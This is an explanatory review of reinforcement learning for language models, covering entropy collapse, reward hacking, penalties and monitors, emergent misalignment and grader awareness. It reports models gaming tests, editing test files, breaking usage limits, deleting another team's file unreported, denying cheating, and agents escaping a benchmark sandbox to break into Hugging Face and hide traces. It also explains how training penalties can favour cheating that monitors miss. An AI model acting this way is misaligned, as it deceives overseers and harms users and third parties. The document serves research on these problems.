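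Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. With only 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics. With 10,000 varied prompts from real conversations, its score barely changed on one mathematics benchmark and fell on another. Their explanation is that a narrow set of prompts repeatedly reinforces the model's most common approach, which for Qwen was often the right one.

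The same narrow training hurt OLMo 3, an open model without Qwen's strong bias towards correct mathematics. A version that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K but kept most of its general knowledge. Training on varied prompts damaged every ability the researchers tested. The two sets of prompts differed in both size and subject, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of each.

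In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that the outcome depends on the starting model and on hints in the prompt. They replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. With random rewards, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The test used newly generated arithmetic, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain.

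They also trained two versions of OLMo-2, taken from slightly different points before post-training, on exactly the same rollouts and random rewards. When the rollouts came from the earlier version, that version gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs, while the later one gained 4.5. The later version's best run reached 80%, compared with an average of 18%. Training with random rewards therefore depends heavily on chance, and a developer can find the best run only by checking it against correct answers.

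Two OLMo versions started at 3.5% accuracy. After training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. A model's current accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it can gain. This may help explain why the film quotation and the AIME problem had such different results despite similar starting rates.

### Entropy collapse and its remedies

Coverage tends to shrink when answers lose variety. Researchers track this with entropy,

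H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. At 99% and 1%, it is only 0.06. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall towards zero, after which the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The groups in GRPO then contain nothing to compare, so learning stops.

Collapse can happen even when the reward treats every correct solution equally. Suppose a model uses one correct approach 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and makes a mistake in the other 10%. The average reward is 0.9. In a simple model with one adjustable score per approach, the update changes each score in proportion to

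p · (r − average reward)

This gives +0.06 for the common approach, +0.03 for the rarer one and −0.09 for the mistake. Both approaches are correct, but the common one gains twice as much because the model samples it twice as often. Over many updates, the common approach displaces the rarer one.

A model can vary its wording more while giving a narrower range of answers. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per mathematics question and measured both kinds of variety. ProRL raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4%. The entropy of next-token choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. This narrowing is desirable when the model settles on the correct answer, but a developer who watches only token entropy could miss the loss of rare solutions.

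Some remedies act during training. DAPO, for example, raises the upper clipping limit and replaces uninformative groups. Yue and colleagues found that using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 slightly improved coverage, but adding a small KL penalty made it worse, with a much lower pass@128 at a similar pass@1. In theory, the optimum of the penalised objective should keep equally good answers in their original proportions, so that optimum may not predict the results of a short run.

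Verma describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Early fixes made entropy explode instead, and raising the upper clipping limit was not enough by itself. Clip-Cov worked better. This method blocks updates to some of the tokens that are already likely and strongly rewarded, because those updates reduce entropy fastest. More entropy is not always better, as shown when random rewards on varied prompts damaged OLMo.

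Developers can also restore variety after training by raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's, coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Lower entropy therefore explains only part of the loss of coverage.

### What the mathematics results of 2026 add

Most of the evidence for sharpening comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and problems with known answers. The strongest systems have since produced results on problems without known answers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). In December, another set of papers from an internal OpenAI model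 disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the proof-checking program Lean verified the main result.

These systems can produce mathematics that nobody had written down, so they cannot have got these results by recalling published solutions. The results also make it implausible that current training methods as a whole limit models to problems people have already solved.

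These results do not show that reinforcement learning created the ability. OpenAI has not published the training recipes, so the gains could come from larger or better pre-training, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, more computing time per problem, or a combination. It is also unclear how many attempts the model made at each problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, but a system can explore many approaches after one prompt. A new proof may also consist entirely of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, as in the composition experiments.

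To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, researchers would need a copy of the model from before that stage. They could give both versions the same open problems and the same total number of tokens, then verify the answers with a proof checker. Giving both versions the same number of attempts instead would favour whichever one writes longer answers.

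## Reward hacking: how it arises, how it shows and what reduces it

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A model that finds an easier way to score can earn more reward without getting better at its task. OpenAI described an early example in 2016, from a boat-racing game. The reward counted targets hit along the course, and the designers assumed that a high score would require finishing the race. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, yet its average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

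A language model may exploit flaws in a test suite, a judging model or a learned reward model like the ones Gao and colleagues deliberately over-optimised. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking a systemic vulnerability of RLHF and related methods. Much of the recent evidence comes from coding and other agent tasks, where researchers can check afterwards what the agent did.

### Mistakes, cheating and unclear instructions

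Suppose a user supplies three tests and asks for a function that sorts numbers. Storing the three expected outputs and returning them is a hack, because the function doesn't sort at all and works only on the tests. A function that sorts but mishandles negative numbers contains an honest error, even if it passes because no test includes one.

A model's behavior is harder to classify when its instructions conflict. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026), Ozer and Nti gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so no correct solution could pass all five. They prompted each model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told it that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted an attempt as cheating if the model edited the test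 file or wrote code that passed the faulty test.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts in which the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

In 97% of the cheating attempts, the models' reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the specification. Their stated attitudes did not predict their behaviour, since GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas the researchers gave it beforehand.

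Ozer and Nti then told agents that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, that they should leave the faulty test failing, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. No model cheated in 280 new attempts, whereas the five models that had cheated before had done so in 88% of the matching attempts. Much of the original cheating therefore depended on how the models resolved an ambiguity that the operator had left open. The researchers added this comparison after seeing their main results, and it cannot separate the effect of a clear priority from the effect of an acceptable way to fail. Ambiguity also does not explain why some models did not disclose what they had done. Kimi K3 broke the specification as often as Qwen but usually disclosed it, which would let a user correct the test.

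Clear instructions worked less well on hacking challenges, where an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such challenges. A prompt that banned cheating, listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still obtained some flags by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more under some of the new instructions. Instructions may have worked less well here because a ban alone gives no credit for an honest failure.

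### How faulty tests train a model to cheat

If a grader gives full reward to a program that passes the supplied tests, the update reinforces a hack just as it would a real solution. On hard problems it may reinforce the hack especially strongly. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem it cannot yet solve. Seven are honest failures and one passes by exploiting a gap in the tests. GRPO, which gives rare successes extra weight, assigns each honest failure an advantage of −0.38 and the hack +2.65, the same as a genuine solution would get in its place.

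*HACKTRACE* (2026) measured reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO on 200 coding problems for 120 steps. The reward depended only on whether the program passed visible tests. Another language model classified 82% to 91% of the passing solutions as cheats. Only 5% to 8% of all attempts passed honestly. With a strong penalty for suspected cheating, 30.8% did, so the faulty reward had also kept the model from learning honest solutions that it was capable of learning.

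Even an accurate reward can teach a model to break rules if it measures only the work done. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on simulated office and software tasks. In one task, the agent completed jobs using its own computing resources and a limited number of calls to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the software didn't enforce it, and extra calls got more real work done. Shen counted a violation as profitable if it earned more reward than any strategy within the rules could have.

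| | Before training | Trained on task reward | Trained with a penalty for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with a limited allowance (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Profitable violations with a limited allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done with a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A developer who checked only the quality of the work would have seen steady improvement. The model did become more capable, as the last row shows, but most of its extra output under the tighter limit came from breaking that limit. In another task, where the reward depended on reports about software repairs, the reported score approached its maximum while actual repair fell.

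Diluting such tasks with harmless ones slowed the learning of violations but did not prevent it. After the same amount of training, the violation rate on the outside-service task was 18.8% when a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable violation and 81.3% when all of them did. With the diluted mixture, the rate had reached 97.9% after 128 updates. This may help explain why reward hacking persists even though leaky training environments are probably becoming rarer, a question raised in the forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*. The post's own tentative explanation is that environments teach inconsistent lessons about when to give up or refuse, so a model may learn to disregard what the simulated user would want.

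### How often current models cheat

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares 20 models on ordinary agent tasks by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal while technically meeting it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

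| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Gemini 4 Neon figure comes from the tracker itself. The others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, which also reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

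These differences are too large to dismiss, but the rates depend on which tasks are tested. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and in none of the 120 attempts with contradictory tests. A low average can also include frequent cheating in one scenario. A model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but a model may still detect that it is being tested. The score also excludes any cheating that the testers miss. Because the tracker tests finished models, its results can't be used to determine whether reinforcement learning or another part of training caused the cheating.

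Tests on harder tasks are less reassuring. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Kouremetis found that cheating accounted for 37.1% of successes when the prompt did not forbid it. Excluding those successes lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, so reward hacking can make a model look much more capable than it is.

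### Why a penalty can favour concealed cheating

An obvious response is to withhold the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating during training. In *Fixed or just hidden?* (November 2026), Hochberg used a simple model from evolutionary theory to work out when this would replace open cheating with cheating that the monitor detects less often.

The argument's first premise is that training makes a behaviour more common when it earns more than the alternatives, after costs. The model does not have to plan any deception for this to happen. The second premise is that cheating keeps its reward whenever the monitor misses it. The third is that concealment lowers the chance of detection by more than it costs. Suppose a task is worth 1, the monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, and concealment costs 0.1. The expected payoffs, before subtracting a cost that both kinds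 of cheating share, are:

| | No penalty | Detected cheating earns nothing | No cheating earns anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Without a penalty, open cheating earns slightly more reward than concealed cheating. With the penalty, concealed cheating earns more, because concealment avoids an expected loss of 0.6 while reducing reward by only 0.1.

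The last premise is that honest work earns less reward than concealed cheating, and whether it holds depends on the task. Suppose the shared deduction for cheating is 0.05, so that concealed cheating earns 0.65, and the deduction for honest effort on a solvable task is 0.1. If the agent assigns probability w to the task being impossible, the expected reward for honest work is 0.9 · (1 − w), which is higher than the reward for concealed cheating only when w is below about 28%. The penalty therefore restores honest work on tasks that the agent is likely to solve and favours concealment on the rest. On a task that is certainly impossible, the monitor would have to catch more than 85% of concealed cheating to make giving up the better option.

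A penalty can also seem to work for a while. In Hochberg's model, the time concealed cheating takes to overtake open cheating grows with the logarithm of how rare it is at first. If open cheating starts out a million times more common, this takes only twice as long as if it starts out a thousand times more common. Concealment may be less likely to take over in real training, since a model cannot learn from behaviour that never appears in its rollouts. In some of Hochberg's simulations, very rare concealment did not spread before the run ended.

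A fall in detected cheating can therefore mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. Hochberg suggests comparing the training monitor with a second monitor that isn't used in training or in choosing which version to release. Suppose 10% of attempts contain concealed cheating, and the training monitor catches 20% of it while the second catches 70%. The second monitor will then flag 5 percentage points more attempts. If cheating has stopped, the difference should be zero. The second monitor must have known error rates and miss different cases from the first, because two monitors that miss the same cases will agree even while the cheating continues.

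### Larger penalties and the Hugging Face incident

Withholding the reward is a mild penalty, because an agent that cannot solve the task honestly has no reward to lose. The economists Gans and Holden (October 2026) pointed out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that developers can set larger penalties in training. In their analysis, even rare random audits can deter every violation if evidence of the violation survives, the agent cannot find out in advance what the audit will check, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the reward.

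In the worked example, an added fine of F lowers the payoff of concealed cheating from 0.65 to 0.65 − 0.2F, so any fine above 3.25 makes concealed cheating worse than giving up. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, the fine has to exceed about 4.3. A fine doesn't deter concealed cheating if the monitor never catches it. Gans and Holden similarly find that no fine deters every violation if agents can easily erase the evidence. They also find that stronger audits lead agents that still break the rules to conceal more, which can lower the share that auditors catch.

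Both papers apply this reasoning to an incident in July 2026. While OpenAI was running a benchmark of how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for solutions and details of the scoring. According to Hochberg, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents also tried to disguise what they had done, although OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors used.

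Gans and Holden argue that the incentives made this kind of behaviour likely. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer. The agents expected a check on their methods, but they thought the worst penalty would be disqualification, which would take away at most the credit for the task. On a task they could not solve, an unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse than stopping. Because the evidence of the main violation survived, Gans and Holden attribute the failures to the size of the penalty and to a fixed grader that agents could benefit from studying in advance.

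This explanation fits the known facts, but the authors constructed it afterwards. As Hochberg says, the incident does not establish that earlier penalties had taught the agents to hide violations.

### Experiments with penalties

Hochberg reviews nine experiments on training or selection against detected misbehaviour and finds them broadly consistent with the theory. In one, a second model penalised a reasoning model whenever it detected cheating. After limited training, the reasoning model was more capable and better behaved, but after prolonged training it went on cheating without revealing its intent. In another, models trained against an inaccurate lie detector deceived in more than 85% of their answers, while models trained against a more accurate one answered honestly. None of the experiments measured the detection rates and costs in the theory, so they do not test its thresholds.

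Other results show that a strong penalty can work. *HACKTRACE* subtracted λ · ψ from the reward, where ψ is a monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 1, a successful cheat could still score at least as well as an honest failure, and 30% to 39% of passing solutions were cheats. With λ = 10, a suspicion score of just over 0.1 cancelled the whole reward, and the share of cheats fell to 1.5%. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 95.9% to 4.0%. A judge separate from the training monitor counted the cheats, so these figures are more convincing than a fall in the monitor's own score. However, the runs were short, and Hochberg's theory predicts that concealment may take time to spread.

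Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, another research project. It had trained coding models with penalties from probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The share of runs with a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the pass rate on a visible test and the pass rate on all tests fell as the penalty rose:

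| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a large gap | 72% | 53% | 34% | 14% |

Stronger penalties were thus associated with better behaviour, contrary to a simple reading of the concealment argument. But the probe did not reliably identify the runs that had gone well. Of the 119 runs with a low suspicion score, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points. Hochberg then had a frozen copy of the original model read each trained model's text, and applied the same probe to the frozen copy. Only 67 of the 119 runs also passed this check, and 33 of those had a gap of more than 10 points. Honest mistakes can also cause a gap, so some of these runs may not involve cheating.

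Shen's penalty removed profitable violations in the outside-service task because the environment recorded every call and could detect every violation. The penalty kept about four fifths of the productivity gain when the agent had a larger allowance. On new tasks in which the rules changed midway, agents trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of jobs without a violation, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on task reward alone. The penalty only partly reduced violations in a model that had already learned to break the rules. Few real tasks have such a complete record, and the theory predicts the most trouble where detection is incomplete.

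### Removing the payoff and rewarding honest reports

If cheating earns no reward even when undetected, hiding it has a drawback and no benefit. A developer can reduce the reward for cheating by repairing faulty tests, scoring programs on tests the agent never sees and removing impossible tasks. Locking the test files would not be enough, because agents in the experiment with contradictory tests edited the test file in only 27 of 467 cheating attempts. In the other 440, they changed their own code to satisfy the faulty test.

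The faults are hard to find. Developers fix the ones they know about, so any that remain are likely to be those their monitors miss. Shen's results with a diluted training mixture suggest that a minority of faulty tasks can still do considerable damage. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the exploit, aims to limit what else the model learns from hacking, but training still rewards the exploit.

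Some impossible tasks will always get through, so a developer can reward an agent for correctly reporting the problem. After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its graders to give credit for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This reward has to exceed what concealed cheating would earn, which was 0.65 in the worked example, so 0.8 would be enough on a task that is certainly impossible.

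A generous reward for reporting a task as impossible also encourages the agent to give up too soon. In the example, an agent whose reports are never checked would get more reward by reporting any task with more than an 11% chance of being impossible. If the developer checks about a quarter of the reports and gives no reward for false ones, the threshold rises to 28%, the point at which concealed cheating would otherwise have become worthwhile. Checking more than that makes reporting less attractive, and concealed cheating again becomes the best option over a range of probabilities. To find the right rate, the developer needs to know how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which can't be determined from the monitor's own flags.

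The timing of the reward for reports mattered in Hochberg's simulations. When it was introduced together with the penalty, reports had not displaced concealed cheating by the end of about half the runs with plain gradient updates and all the runs with Adam, a widely used optimiser. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly every run. The simulations used a small network, and Hochberg notes that nobody has tested whether the payoff conditions hold for language models. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, agents reported the conflict in 279 of 280 attempts when told in the prompt that this was acceptable. This offers some support, though only indirect, because the models were already trained and were given an instruction rather than a reward during training.

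### Restricting updates to trusted directions

Another approach leaves the faulty reward in place and limits how it can change the model. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, noticed that the main direction of parameter change stayed fairly constant in a normal run but turned sharply in a run with reward hacking. They therefore trained the model briefly on clean examples with supervised fine-tuning and extracted the K directions that accounted for most of the change. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient G with

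U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ gives more weight to those that mattered most in the clean training. The formula discards any part of the update that lies outside these directions.

Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompt. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model began exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps. Its true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.51, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to 0 after two. With one, five or ten trusted directions, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53 after each pass. The version with one direction showed no sustained hacking in 400 steps, while those with five and ten showed none until about step 200. The researchers call the study preliminary and claim only that the method delays hacking.

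The method needs clean examples that resemble the task, and it may block useful changes that those examples did not require. It also raised peak performance only slightly, from 0.51 to at most 0.54. A developer who can measure true performance could do almost as well by stopping ordinary training when performance peaks. The method would be more useful when developers can't measure true performance during training, if it also works on larger models and other loopholes.

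## What reward training teaches beyond the task

Reward training can change how a model behaves on tasks it never practised, because each update alters parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. A model may become less honest elsewhere if it learns to cheat on unit tests, or more honest if it learns to admit uncertainty in medical conversations. What carries over depends partly on why the model did what earned the reward, which the score doesn't measure.

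### Equal rewards for different motives

Two models can fix a bug in the same way for different reasons. One does it because the user wants a working program, and the other because it expects a grader to run the tests. Both fixes earn the same reward, so training reinforces whatever led to each. The models behave differently only when the tests don't match what the user wants.

"Motive" here means how a model's behaviour would change with circumstances. The first model would write different code if told that the user wanted something else, and the second would do so if told that the grader rewarded something else. The term implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.

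Older machine-learning systems had the same problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The usual remedy is more varied training, such as moving the coin. This works less well against a model that predicts what the grader will reward, because a correct prediction earns full reward however the training tasks vary.

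Wanting reward is only one of the motives that fit the training data. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no extra chain of reasoning, but that other goals share both properties. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the training tasks drove how the agents generalised. Two training sets with equally accurate rewards could therefore teach different goals if different features stand out in each.

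### Measuring the pressure on a trait

On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which parts of training make an unwanted trait more common. The researchers, who include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it across different training pipelines and models. They hope that measurements will help settle arguments about how traits spread, which so far have been mostly qualitative.

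A short calculation, which does not come from their paper, shows what such a pressure can look like. The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy applies to any trait. When β is large compared with the differences in reward, it reduces to

change in the trait's rate ≈ q(1 − q) · (r₁ − r₀) / β

Here q is the share of answers that show the trait at the start, r₁ is their average reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the other answers. Take an agent that sometimes reads the grading script before it starts work, and suppose a fifth of its training tasks have faulty tests. With invented numbers and β = 1, the calculation is:

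| | Sound tasks | Tasks with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training | 80% | 20% |
| Answers with the trait (q) | 5% | 40% |
| Extra reward for the trait (r₁ − r₀) | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Change in the rate on these tasks | −0.5 points | +12 points |
| Contribution to the overall rate | −0.4 points | +2.4 points |

The trait becomes about 2 points more common overall, even though it lowers the reward on four fifths of the tasks. If the developer fixed the faulty tests, the trait would become less common.

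When two motives lead to equally good answers, r₁ equals r₀ and the formula predicts no change in the balance between them. The balance then depends on what the model was like beforehand and on how learning spreads between tasks, which the formula leaves out because it treats every task separately. According to *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), rewarding a behaviour makes the model more skilled at it and strengthens the motive behind it relative to the alternatives. In this account, both effects spread to other tasks to the extent that those tasks are similar.

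Reward-seeking may have an advantage over narrower habits because working out what the grader wants helps with almost every task, while a habit such as skipping difficult tests helps only with certain coding tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to develop the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks were diverse enough, and the diversity required followed a power law. If real training works like this, a developer who adds varied tasks to discourage narrow tricks could be encouraging reward-seeking.

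### Emergent misalignment from reward hacking

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour more broadly. Researchers found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice and behave deceptively in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. These models learned from examples of bad behaviour, so the finding did not show whether reward hacking could have the same effect.

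In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic first trained a model on documents containing factual knowledge about reward hacks. They then applied reinforcement learning in environments where such hacks worked, and the model reliably learned to use them. At about the same point in training, it started to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. This account follows the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

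The experiment shows what can happen once a model hacks regularly, but it cannot show how often an ordinary training run would reach that point, because the researchers supplied the knowledge. The model was rewarded only for passing the graders' checks, so its attempts at sabotage must have come from generalisation or from something it had learned earlier.

One explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training makes some of them more prominent. In experiments that Jagadeesh and colleagues review, researchers found internal features that correspond to toxic characters. Strengthening these features made models misbehave on a wide range of tasks.

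The Bayesian reading of reinforcement learning makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a model acts as a careful assistant 99% of the time and as a cheat 1% of the time. The careful assistant exploits a faulty test in 1% of attempts and the cheat in 50%. After a single exploit, the probability that the cheat was responsible is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34%

A second exploit would raise the probability that the behaviour comes from the cheat to 96%. If training shifts the model towards whichever character best explains the rewarded behaviour, the model will also pick up the cheat's other habits. The numbers are invented, and a neural network may not contain such distinct characters.

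Reinforcement learning does not always cause broad misalignment. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a version of o3 that had been through extensive reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. They found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning when they ran some of the tests from Anthropic's experiment, and they never saw the model adopt a villainous character. Successful reward hacking was also very rare during the capabilities training. The two results are consistent if broad misalignment comes from rewarding hacks, though the models and training differed in many other ways.

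### Inoculation prompting

If a hack changes the model because of what it implies about the model's character, a developer can try to change what the hack implies. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to hard-code the solution so that the tests pass. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

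In the calculation above, the careful assistant almost never exploited a faulty test. If the prompt asks for an exploit, a careful assistant might comply half the time, as often as the cheat does. The exploit then gives no evidence about which character produced it, and the probability that it was the cheat stays at 1%.

Wichers and colleagues found that the method reduced the learning of undesired behaviour in four settings that used supervised fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a second paper with the same main title, showed that it can be selective. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still used capitals. They also found that one general instruction, which told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant,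 almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, so a developer may not have to predict every bad trait separately. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that this kind of prompt also reduced the broader misalignment that followed reward hacking in Anthropic's experiment.

Part of the measured benefit of inoculation prompting may arise because a model can learn to show a trait only when the prompt resembles the training prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* calls this problem conditionalization. Even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can have this effect. In the language example, removing the instruction might reduce the model's use of capitals, the good trait, as well as its use of Spanish, the bad one. Varying the instruction's wording across training examples reduced the problem, because the model had no single phrase to associate with the trait.

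Conditional behaviour is also a safety problem because ordinary tests may not include whatever triggers it. Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context brings it out. In reinforcement learning, telling the model to hack also makes it hack more often, which leaves fewer rollouts in which it could learn an honest solution.

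### Reasoning about the grader

Reward training can affect a model's motives without making it broadly malicious. The model may just pay more attention to how people and programs will score it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. Someone playing a role-playing game metagames when she chooses a move by guessing what the game's author had in mind.

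Metagaming became more common during part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which the model had not trained on, the share of answers in which it remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capabilities tests, but metagaming in the wider sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, since in one environment metagaming steadily increased while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also searched more often for a grader in its working files and began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

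The model's metagaming depended on the stated consequences of its score. In one test, it read that a high score on a set of questions would stop its developers from deploying it. In this version, the model remarked on being evaluated more often as training progressed, but it did not do so in a version where a low score would prevent deployment.

More talk about oversight did not consistently lead to worse actions. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its private answers, the rate of misaligned actions was close to the same at the end of training as at the start. The researchers acknowledge that the chains of thought do not directly show why the model took such actions, and the forum post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* is sceptical of the published examples. But some are hard to dismiss, such as one in which the model wrote that it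 cared only about the grade for the conversation.

Anthropic has seen similar reasoning in early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated about what a grader would probably check, according to documentation cited by Højmark and colleagues. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what it did.

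### Changing what a model believes about the grader

A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, so its chain of thought is an unreliable measure of its motives. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure the effect of such beliefs directly, by changing what a model believed the grader rewards and recording how its behaviour changed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on this belief.

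Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well. The preferences were false and often implausible, so a model might have treated them as untrue. It might also have treated the prompt as a test. When a prompt described a conflict between the grader and the user, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the user.

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning instead. They trained each model on generated articles, memos and transcripts that presented the chosen preference as an established fact. The documents described what people or graders rewarded, but never how an AI model responded, so that the model could not simply copy the response.

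Beliefs about one party can spread to another. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. In one copy of the model, for example, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. In a second copy, the preferences were reversed. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. The measure of reward-seeking is

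Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = log(R / (1 − R))

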